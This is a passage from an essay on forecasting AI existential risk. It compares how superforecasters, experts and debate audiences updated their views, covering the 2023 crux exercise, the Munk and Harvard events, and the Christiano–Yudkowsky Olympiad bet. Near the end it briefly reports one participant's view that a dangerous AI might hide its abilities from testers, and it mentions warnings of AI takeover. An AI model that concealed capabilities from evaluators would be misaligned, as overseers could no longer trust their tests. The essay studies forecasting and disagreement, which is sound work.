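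Three concerned participants lowered their forecasts in spring 2023 because of the political and public response to AI. More than three years later, AI gets far more political attention, but there is still no American testing law or international pause, so those three would have reason to revisit their forecasts.

### The five alignment researchers

Another question was whether at least three of five AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The five are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

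Christiano has given no sign that his fears have halved. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's article on the Hinton Lectures. That isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe, because people might survive a takeover, as one concerned participant argued in 2023, but it doesn't suggest that he is much less worried. Soares's fears are even less likely to have halved, since he co-wrote a 2025 book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

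If neither of them changes course, the answer will be "yes" only if Nanda, Ngo and Shah all announce that their estimates have halved. A researcher whose estimate fell but who didn't say so publicly wouldn't count. Increases wouldn't count either, so the answer would be "no" even if all five researchers doubled their estimates. The concerned group rated this question among its most informative, but it will learn less from a "no" than it would from the researchers' actual numbers.

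### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament included short-term questions partly so that its organizers could see whose judgment to trust on the long-term ones. In 2025, the Institute checked the 38 that had resolved. A summary of the results by the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
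|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The experts were closer, but they too gave each of these results less than a 50% chance.

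The results on other subjects weaken this as evidence for the people who worry about AI. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

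The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Their better forecasts on AI may owe something to knowledge of the subject, but they may also come from a general expectation that technology moves fast. The superforecasters tended to expect slow change, which helped them on hydrogen but not on AI. That is a reasonable default, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or another that continued the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

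The Institute also found that forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their forecasts of various long-term risks. None of the correlations was statistically significant. This evidence gives skeptics no grounds to dismiss the concerned group as poor forecasters, nor does it show that the concerned group has been the better judge. However, the accuracy scores seem to combine all the subjects, so they don't show whether the people who were right about AI in particular were also more worried.

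Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But it adds that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they don't think benchmarks measure the right thing. High scores wouldn't settle a disagreement between that person and someone who expects human-level AI soon, since both would have expected them.

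People have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Experts did better but also expected slower progress, and those who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies. Todd includes himself among those who underestimated it.

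Other questions from 2022 resolve in 2030, and some are more central to the dispute. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Can AI now forecast better than superforecasters?

One 2023 question was whether an AI system in 2030 would be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 standard questions, half with long statistical records behind them and half without.

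The Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its benchmark, meaning that the difference between them was too small to detect statistically. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and accepts that AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying that AI forecasters equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions.

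Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, is more cautious. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it complains that the Institute made superforecasters sound more bullish about when AI would overtake them than the Institute's full report justified.

A "yes" would require more than matching one skilled person, because a team of ten is considerably harder to match. In the 2022 tournament, the median of a group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A "yes" also wouldn't mean that AI could take over an exercise like the one in 2023. That whole exercise relied on conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

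### Have superforecasters become more worried?

Settling the question about superforecasters requires a new survey in 2030 of those who took part in the 2022 tournament. The question is whether their median estimate of existential risk from AI by 2100 will be at least 5%. In 2022 it was 0.38%. Forecasts by other superforecasters are some evidence about the likely answer, but can't settle it.

The best evidence comes from LEAP, because the same people answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale of technological importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters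 who took part both times.

| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The gap between the two groups more than halved in nine months, though no one arranged a discussion between them. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts. At first, they most often picked "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level (38%), but by spring 2026 they most often picked "technology of the century" (43%). On some questions, they had come to expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

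Superforecasters on the panel also gave an average chance of 8.5% that AI will matter as much by 2040 as the rise of humans did. By contrast, the skeptics' median forecast in 2023 was that AI would not displace people as the main force in the world until 2450. These forecasts came from different people answering different questions, but anyone who accepts the 8.5% estimate can't dismiss the concerned group's timetable as absurd.

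People can come to believe that AI will matter more without fearing it more. Of the superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public. Yet the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters now seem to expect great benefits and some serious accidents, which is close to what many of the skeptics believed in 2023.

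The Institute's summary of its May and June 2026 survey gives median forecasts of catastrophe for experts but not for superforecasters. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for a disaster of about the same size, so there is little sign of growing alarm. However, LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so the lower figures may only reflect who is on the panel.

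People who think about AI risk still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with the experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Amodei's figure happens to match the concerned group's median at the start of the 2023 exercise.

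### The 22 participants

None of this shows what the people in the 2023 exercise now believe. Some of the superforecasters on LEAP's panel may have taken part in 2022 or 2023, but the Institute's summaries of its 2026 surveys don't identify them or report their answers separately.

They would be worth asking because they committed themselves to numbers. Gus and Kim, for example, said they would go up to 5% after a "yes" on the dangerous-capabilities question, though they have no reason to do so yet. Participants who answered the mathematics question in 2023 also forecast how likely they would think existential catastrophe was if AI solved one of those problems, and AI has now done so, more than three years before the deadline. Comparing a new forecast from each of them with the old conditional one would show how well they had predicted their own reactions, although they would also have seen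 a lot of other news since then.

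## Do other structured exchanges about AI risk change minds?

People have also argued about AI risk in a lecture hall, on a debating stage, in text chats and in a jointly written essay. These exchanges are less well documented than the 2023 exercise, but they involved people who did not take part in it, including newcomers to the subject and some of the best-known figures on each side.

| Exchange | Whose views it recorded | Did they look for cruxes? | Recorded movement |
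|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard book talk, March 2026 | 89 people in the audience | No | Average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Munk Debate, June 2023 | The audience | No | "Yes" vote fell from 67% to 64% |
| Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo, Christiano and others, late 2021 | AI safety specialists | Yes | No change of position, but one public bet |
| Joint statement on "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", 2025 | Authors of two rival accounts of AI's future | Yes | None on the long-term dispute |

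### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the five alignment researchers in the 2023 question. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

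In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The main question asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

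The average answer rose by about 6 points, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who didn't, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more their answers tended to change.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change in points |
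|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The result in the first row is hard to attribute to chance. Nine people changed their answers, and all nine went up. If rises and falls had been equally likely, that would happen once in 512 tries. The last row is much weaker evidence. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, and both would go down by chance one time in four.

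An hour is short enough to rule out the news as a cause, whereas the eight weeks of the 2023 exercise were not. The pattern also fits Alexander's guess that many forecasters in the 2022 tournament had never really encountered the arguments. People may well change their forecasts when they first hear an argument. Someone who has heard it before should already have allowed for it, so hearing it again gives them little reason to change their forecast. The 2023 skeptics had already encountered the arguments by the end of their reading.

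But the talk created a disagreement between people who knew a lot about the subject and people who knew little. The two groups gave similar estimates beforehand, and those who knew less gave higher ones afterward. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs. But a skilled speaker who persuaded people unfamiliar with the counterarguments would produce the same result.

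Both researchers were on stage, and Soares was arguing for the conclusion the audience moved toward. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The attendees had also chosen to come to a talk about Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was around 50% before anyone spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Because the Harvard question assumed that nobody would interfere with the companies, it excluded the political response that had led three of the concerned participants to lower their forecasts in 2023.

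### A vote before and after a debate

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, ask the audience to vote on a motion before and after each debate. On June 22, 2023, the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. According to Munk Debates' page *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the opponents won with a swing of three points.

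The change in the vote is a weak basis for declaring a winner. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the organizers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, could not find out how many people replied. If worried people were slightly less likely to answer the email, the "yes" vote would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

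Random switching could also have produced the whole swing. The "yes" side began with 67% of the audience, so it had about twice as many people to lose as the "no" side. If 9% of each side switched at random, about 6% of the audience would leave "yes" and 3% would join it, taking "yes" from 67% to 64%.

Audience opinion at the Munk debate shifted by a net three percentage points. A summary posted by Munk Debates (2023) reports this as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions, but far more could have switched, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Before the debate, 92% had said that they might change their minds, and the number who did is unknown.

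A yes-or-no vote also misses most of what the 2023 exercise measured. Someone who went from 90% sure of the motion to 55% sure would vote "yes" both times. The motion set no threshold for how likely a disaster has to be before AI "poses an existential threat", so a person who put the risk at 1% could reasonably vote either way. One of the 2023 skeptics, who called 1% a high risk, might well have voted "yes".

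The vote also doesn't show which argument people accepted, since a "no" voter might have agreed with either LeCun or Mitchell. LeCun thought that AI could far surpass people but that its makers would keep it under control. Mitchell thought it would remain below human level for a long time. A sudden leap in AI's abilities should have worried Mitchell much more than LeCun, so they had different cruxes.

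The more basic problem is that the vote measured the audience's views, not those of the speakers who disagreed. A vote can show how well four speakers persuaded strangers in an evening, which is useful to anyone who wants to influence the public. But nobody asked the speakers whether they had changed their minds. They also had little reason to look for a shared crux, because a debater who admits that one discovery would change their mind gives the other side something to use against them.

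One skeptic who commented on von Wendt's post did move toward Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points the skeptic already knew. As at Harvard, new arguments produced the shift.

### Specialists look for a disagreement they can test

In late 2021, MIRI researchers held long written conversations with other specialists and published the logs almost unedited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, argued most of the pessimists' side. His main opponents were Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who are all among the five alignment researchers.

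Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI able to save the world from other AIs would have to be very good at searching for plans that achieve a goal, and that anything that good at it is dangerous by default. He called this kind of reasoning "consequentialism". Ngo doubted that the idea was precise enough to predict anything and asked what it had predicted in advance. In the log published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was treating the idea like Newton's theory of gravity, which predicted a new planet, when it was more like probability theory, a tool for organizing what people already know. Ngo replied that asking for predictions was like asking for bets, because both help "distinguish post-hoc confabulations from actual predictions". They therefore also disagreed about whether the theory needed to pass a test, which they had to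 settle before they could choose one.

Ngo then listed suspected differences, one of which turned out not to exist. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while still far from general intelligence, and thought Yudkowsky expected otherwise. Yudkowsky wrote in the margin that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", so when AI helped prove it in November 2026, the result counted against neither of them. Yudkowsky did not extend this to AI that can design advanced nanomachinery. By his own account, such an AI would be powerful enough to decide humanity's future, so it would be a bad idea to wait for that test.

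Other differences were untestable for different reasons. Ngo predicted that chimpanzees could do various manual jobs if they were as motivated as people to learn from one another and grew up in an equally rich culture. Yudkowsky thought that existing kinds of AI lacked certain abilities needed for general intelligence, but he refused to list them because a correct list might help someone build it. Ngo called this a big sticking point and asked how they could get around it. Double crux can't solve this problem because it requires people to be willing to say what their view rests on.

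Shah read the debate afterward and thought it had neglected "a major crux", whether AI with limited abilities could do better alignment research than people. Shah thought it might, which would let people use fairly safe systems to prepare for dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thought any AI good enough at alignment research to save the world would already be dangerous. This question looks easier to test than most of the others, although Shah and Yudkowsky would still have to agree on how much help is enough and how to tell whether the AI is dangerous.

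In MIRI's summary of the conversations, nobody changes position. Ngo did mention having been closer to Yudkowsky's view on whether AI could gradually progress from memorizing patterns to general intelligence, but that was before the success of the GPT language models.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected the impact of existing methods to grow gradually and fairly predictably as companies used more computing power. Yudkowsky expected a surprise, followed quickly by AI that could save or destroy the world. They looked for a nearer event on which their forecasts differed and settled on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, between 2022 and 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky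 put it at 16% or more.

Christiano also said that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, he would have to lower them slightly if no AI won gold, to about 24% and 28%. On the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used, learning the result scored about 1% of the maximum for each question, compared with about 2% for their concerned group's better cruxes.

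The stakes between the two men were just as lopsided. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal should double his credibility relative to Christiano's. Without one, Christiano's relative credibility would rise by a factor of 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1. Christiano at first suggested that onlookers adjust the weight they gave each man accordingly, but withdrew the advice when a commenter objected that neither had studied the question carefully.

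Christiano didn't think the bet addressed their central disagreement. He wrote that it provided little evidence about whether AI progress is continuous, and that plenty of other questions would provide more, but the two hadn't found one they disagreed on. They had also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky had suggested a doubling of the world economy within four years, which he thought more likely in Christiano's version of the future than in his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but saw that if Yudkowsky was right, he might only be able to collect just before the world ended. One reader remarked that by this stage it was hard to remember the original disagreement.

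In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the organizers certified its result. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved "yes" and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

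Yudkowsky won, but it's unclear how much anyone should learn from that. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* points out that Christiano had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says the result was uninformative because of bad luck with the questions. The five that the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than any it had done. Christiano had warned in 2022 that an AI with four chances at gold might well get an easy year.

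When Christiano confirmed that he had lost, he didn't say whether he had made the promised update to 40% and 50%. His November 2026 warning about a takeover within three years suggests that he now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2022. But so much else had happened by then that the medal may have had little to do with the change.

### Rivals who expect the same next few years

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025, are widely read accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* describes AI that takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Writers from both sides tried something closer to double crux at a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements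 about the near future and were surprised to find none.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the two sides agree on. Both thought that AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that developers should have to be open about their safety measures.

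The remaining disagreement was about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as they can but faster and more cheaply. In November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

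By Sabien's standard, this was a success, because the two sides accepted the same if-then statement. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and comes into use within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. But the first condition could take a decade to check, and evidence that it had been met would arrive along with the thing the other side fears. After the magazine Asterisk published the statement, a reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would move each side most. The writers said they were still working together on measures for telling the two futures apart sooner.

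High test scores won't change either side's mind, because both sides expected them. Kapoor and Narayanan think such scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do the job being tested, while the others think some of them are good evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. Their shared forecasts could also be wrong. For example, they agreed that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem already makes that forecast look too cautious, even if a strict reader wouldn't count mathematics as science.

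### One prominent person from each side

The 2023 participants used aliases, and the Harvard and Munk audiences were anonymous. The EA Forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* instead proposes that a leading AI safety researcher and a well-known skeptic work together in public toward a joint belief. It argues that this would show outsiders where the two sides really disagree, expose each side's blind spots, and make concern about AI more respectable.

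The last of these is an odd thing to offer a skeptic, who would be lending their name to the other side's cause. Commenters expected recruitment to be the main difficulty. One predicted that the vast majority of skeptics wouldn't care enough to take part, or hadn't engaged enough with the arguments to represent their side well. Another doubted that any one person could speak for all skeptics, and the Munk Debate supports this, since LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other. That commenter suggested mapping arguments and replies from what skeptics had already published, which wouldn't need their cooperation. But this would lose the main advantage of an adversarial collaboration, which is that skeptics can say what would change their minds.

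According to the post, an adversarial collaboration could fail if the partners only want to prove each other wrong, or if they have only thought experiments to argue from. Teams may also drop out, as many did in a 2019 contest for adversarial collaborations run by the blog Slate Star Codex, where coordinating took a lot of work.

The 2025 joint statement shows that prominent opponents can write something together under their own names. They relied on a go-between, Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The statement focused on the next few years and on policy. Nobody gave a probability of catastrophe in it, so it avoided the question on which participants in the proposed collaboration would have to reach a joint belief.

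### Different scales and different people

The Harvard audience looks more persuadable than the 2023 participants, but some of the difference comes from the response scale. On the Harvard survey, all eleven of the 2023 skeptics would have ticked "under 5%" both times, including the one who went from 0.4% to 1.1%.

The same scale can also exaggerate changes. The concerned participant who went from 21% to 18% would have moved down one range, which would have counted as a fall of 17.5 points. The Harvard newcomers' average rose by 12 points, the same rise the researchers would have calculated if nine of the fifteen had each moved up one 20-point range. Each of those nine could have gone from 41% to 79%, or only from 59% to 61%.

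The comparison can't show whether looking for cruxes helps, because the participants differed too. Those who looked for cruxes were specialists, most of whom had already defended their views in public, while the others were mostly audience members. Newcomers might have changed their views just as much if they had looked for cruxes, and an ordinary debate might not have changed Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views any more than their search for cruxes did.

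Some specialists did change their minds, but none of them credited an opponent's argument. Ngo's view had changed after the GPT models. Bengio told the Munk audience that he had thought superhuman AI was a long way off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between April and November 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters pushed back their median dates by two to four years, citing events and improvements in their forecasting model.

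## Does limited updating count against the norm of naming cruxes?

The 2023 participants did roughly what the norm asks, and their forecasts barely moved. A critic could turn this into an argument:

1. If people's stated reasons drive their beliefs, then people who exchange reasons and name their cruxes should end up closer together.
2. The participants did both for eight weeks.
3. They ended up almost as far apart as they began.
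4. So either stated reasons don't drive belief, or naming cruxes does little.

Rosenberg and colleagues raise the same doubt. They ask how much of people's beliefs comes from explicit argument, how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much from motives unrelated to evidence. They don't conclude that people should stop naming cruxes.

### What readers took from the result

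The report came out in March 2024, and readers drew different lessons from it. In issue *AI #55* of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz listed it as "A Failed Attempt at Adversarial Collaboration" and added, "Minds did not change."

Dylan Matthews, writing for Vox, concluded that the disagreement between the two sides doesn't come from a lack of information or exposure to opposing views. He reasoned that if it did, the exercise would have changed their views more. He was no surer afterward how worried to be about AI, but he better understood why the question is hard.

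Scott Alexander had suggested that the superforecasters of 2022 hadn't absorbed the arguments, but in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) he accepted that the 2023 groups had understood each other. He allowed that the experiment was perhaps "not a resounding success". He thought that the groups mainly disagreed about speed and had similar expectations for the next decade. The claim about similar expectations overstates their agreement, since the median concerned participant gave the dangerous-capabilities question a 25% chance of "yes" and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

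Alexander put the risk at 20%, the same as the concerned group's final median, but he did not share the skeptics' reasons for doubt. He was hopeful mainly because AI might come to seek power only gradually, which would give people time to learn how to align it. He had lowered his estimate after the 2022 tournament and said he wouldn't keep lowering it with every new study. That seems right here, since the 2023 skeptics were drawn from the 2022 tournament and their forecasts were not new evidence.

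80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted a different finding, that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. Someone who wanted to know what the skeptics think could call the exercise a success even if nobody changed their mind.

### Reasons people had already heard

Matthews's inference works only if the discussions gave participants a lot of new information. Many in the concerned group worked on AI safety, and the skeptics had already spent four months in the 2022 tournament. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that good forecasters are good partly because they quickly find the best arguments on each side, so they rarely miss the best one. If these people based their beliefs on reasons, they had already taken most of those reasons into account before April 2023. The Harvard audience fits this explanation,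 since the people who had heard least about AI risk tended to change their answers most.

If reasons drive belief, people should therefore change their views when they meet a reason that is new to them. This happened a few times in 2023, as with the concerned participant who learned about early humans and related species, and the skeptic who began to worry about a period of transition. New reasons can push people in either direction, so a group's median may hardly move even if its members listen carefully.

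Coherence also limits how far skeptics could expect to move. Eleven people who each put the risk at 0.1% should expect at most about one of them ever to reach 1%. A concerned participant who thought the arguments were sound could reasonably have hoped for more movement.

The better evidence that people's stated reasons sometimes don't predict their beliefs comes from individual participants rather than from the medians. Several concerned participants updated their beliefs because of the political response to AI, although they had often said that particular policies would matter little. One skeptic mostly ignored their own step-by-step calculation.

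Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten called it a red flag that political news could move anyone from 25% to 20%, and suspected that the worried experts cared more about drawing attention to policies they favored than about accuracy. But that change only moves the odds against catastrophe from 3:1 to 4:1, which requires the news to be just a third more likely in a world that will avoid catastrophe than in one that won't. News that governments are taking the danger seriously could easily be that much evidence.

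### Searching for cruxes and finding weak ones

The participants looked for cruxes, but most found only weak ones. Rosenberg and colleagues identified the question that mattered most to each participant. For the median participant, that question was worth 5.3% of the maximum value of information in the concerned group and 9.5% in the skeptical group. CFAR originally defined a crux as something that would overturn a belief, and few participants had one by that standard.

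Some pairs did better than the median pair, whose result was about 5%. Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, and Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, could expect the answer to the dangerous-capabilities question to remove 23% of their disagreement. Participants answered a short version of this question and a more carefully worded one, and one or the other was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The median result is a poor guide to what the method can do for two well-matched people.

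Exchanging reasons was also harder than it sounds. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics described the experience in a comment on Astral Codex Ten. The expert had co-written a paper that broke the arrival of transformative AI by 2043 into a series of steps, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a war that would derail progress, and estimated the probability of each. One step, which the paper gave a 16% probability, was that an AI able to do a person's work would cost less than $25 an hour to run.

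A list like this is close to what people need for double crux, because an opponent can point to the number they dispute. The participant shared a draft near the end of the exercise, but it drew little engagement. The participant thought this was mainly because the paper was about the automation of jobs by 2043, whereas the group was arguing about 2100. The participant also guessed that the concerned group assigned substantial probability to futures in which people keep some jobs past 2043 and still lose control to AI before 2100. If so, the two sides could have agreed about every step in the paper and still disagreed about the catastrophe.

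### No answers yet

Even people who had named excellent cruxes weren't obliged to change their forecasts in spring 2023. A crux commits a person to update when its question is answered, and nobody knew the answer to any of the questions by the end of May. Similarly, Christiano wasn't obliged to revise his forecast until AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The 2023 exercise shows that naming cruxes doesn't produce agreement by itself, but it can't show whether people update once their cruxes are resolved.

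Finding a near-term question that could settle the dispute would have been better. But Rosenberg and colleagues think people who disagree this much are unlikely to have one, because if such a question existed, "they would already disagree less."

Suppose some event by 2030 would completely settle a dispute between a concerned person at 20% and a skeptic at 0.12%. Both would then put the risk at *a* if the event happened and at a lower figure, *b*, if it didn't. Let *p* be the concerned person's probability for the event and *q* the skeptic's. Each person's present forecast is the average of *a* and *b*, weighted by how likely they think the event is:

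p × a + (1 − p) × b = 20%

q × a + (1 − q) × b = 0.12%

Subtracting *b* from both sides of each equation and dividing the first by the second gives:

p ÷ q = (20% − b) ÷ (0.12% − b)

This ratio is smallest when *b* is zero, where it equals 167. So the concerned person must think the event is at least 167 times as likely as the skeptic does. For example, the concerned person might give it a 40% chance and the skeptic 0.24%.

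Two informed people will rarely disagree by 167 to 1 about the next seven years. Among the questions from 2023 that resolve by 2030, the largest ratio between the groups' median probabilities was 45, for two separate incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people (9% against 0.2%). People who found a 167 to 1 disagreement would also have an obvious place to start arguing, and might well narrow it before the event. The lack of a decisive question for 2030 is therefore better evidence about this dispute than about the norm.

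### Cruxes that commit people to very little

A critic can answer that these replies make the norm too easy to satisfy. If naming a crux never requires anyone to change their view within their working life, a person can name one and look open-minded for decades without risking anything.

The answers to the dangerous-capabilities question show how much the commitments varied. The last column follows from the other three.

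| Participant | Chance of "yes" | Forecast of catastrophe | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (skeptic) | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | 0.015% |
| Gus (skeptic) | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.34% |
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Riley (concerned) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 24% |
| Ume (concerned) | 6% | 60% | 3% | 64% |

Kim committed to the largest change, to a forecast 250 times as high, but saw only a one in a thousand chance of having to make it. Blake could keep his commitment without anyone noticing. Ume thought testers wouldn't dare give a dangerous system the chance to show these abilities, so a "yes" would probably mean that the system was safe. If the answer is "yes" and everyone updates as they said they would, Gus, the skeptic, will end up more worried than Ume.

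Everyone in the table except Riley expected a "no", and a "no" would move none of them by more than four percentage points. So the critic is right that most of these people could honor their commitments while changing their estimates only slightly. But not all of them can be blamed for this, because someone at 0.02%, like Kim, can have only improbable or weak cruxes if their probabilities are coherent.

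People have more control over how vague a crux is and who judges it. One of the concerned group's most informative questions was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to AI alignment that most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed should work. A "yes" would have lowered the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 2%. But a panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided the answer, so the group would have been relying on the judgment of its own experts. The median skeptic gave "yes" a 5% chance and wouldn't have changed their risk estimate at all in response.

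That points to a more serious problem. Each side preferred its own experts. If three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their forecasts. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them later. The concerned group gave the other side's experts somewhat more credit. Its median forecast would be 28% if the superforecasters of 2022 became much more worried by 2030, and 17% if they didn't.

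Distrust can also undermine a crux that looks neutral. Eve, a skeptic, thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that AI had technically met the conditions of the dangerous-capabilities question. If METR announces a "yes", a skeptic who shares this suspicion can accept that answer and still doubt that anything alarming has happened.

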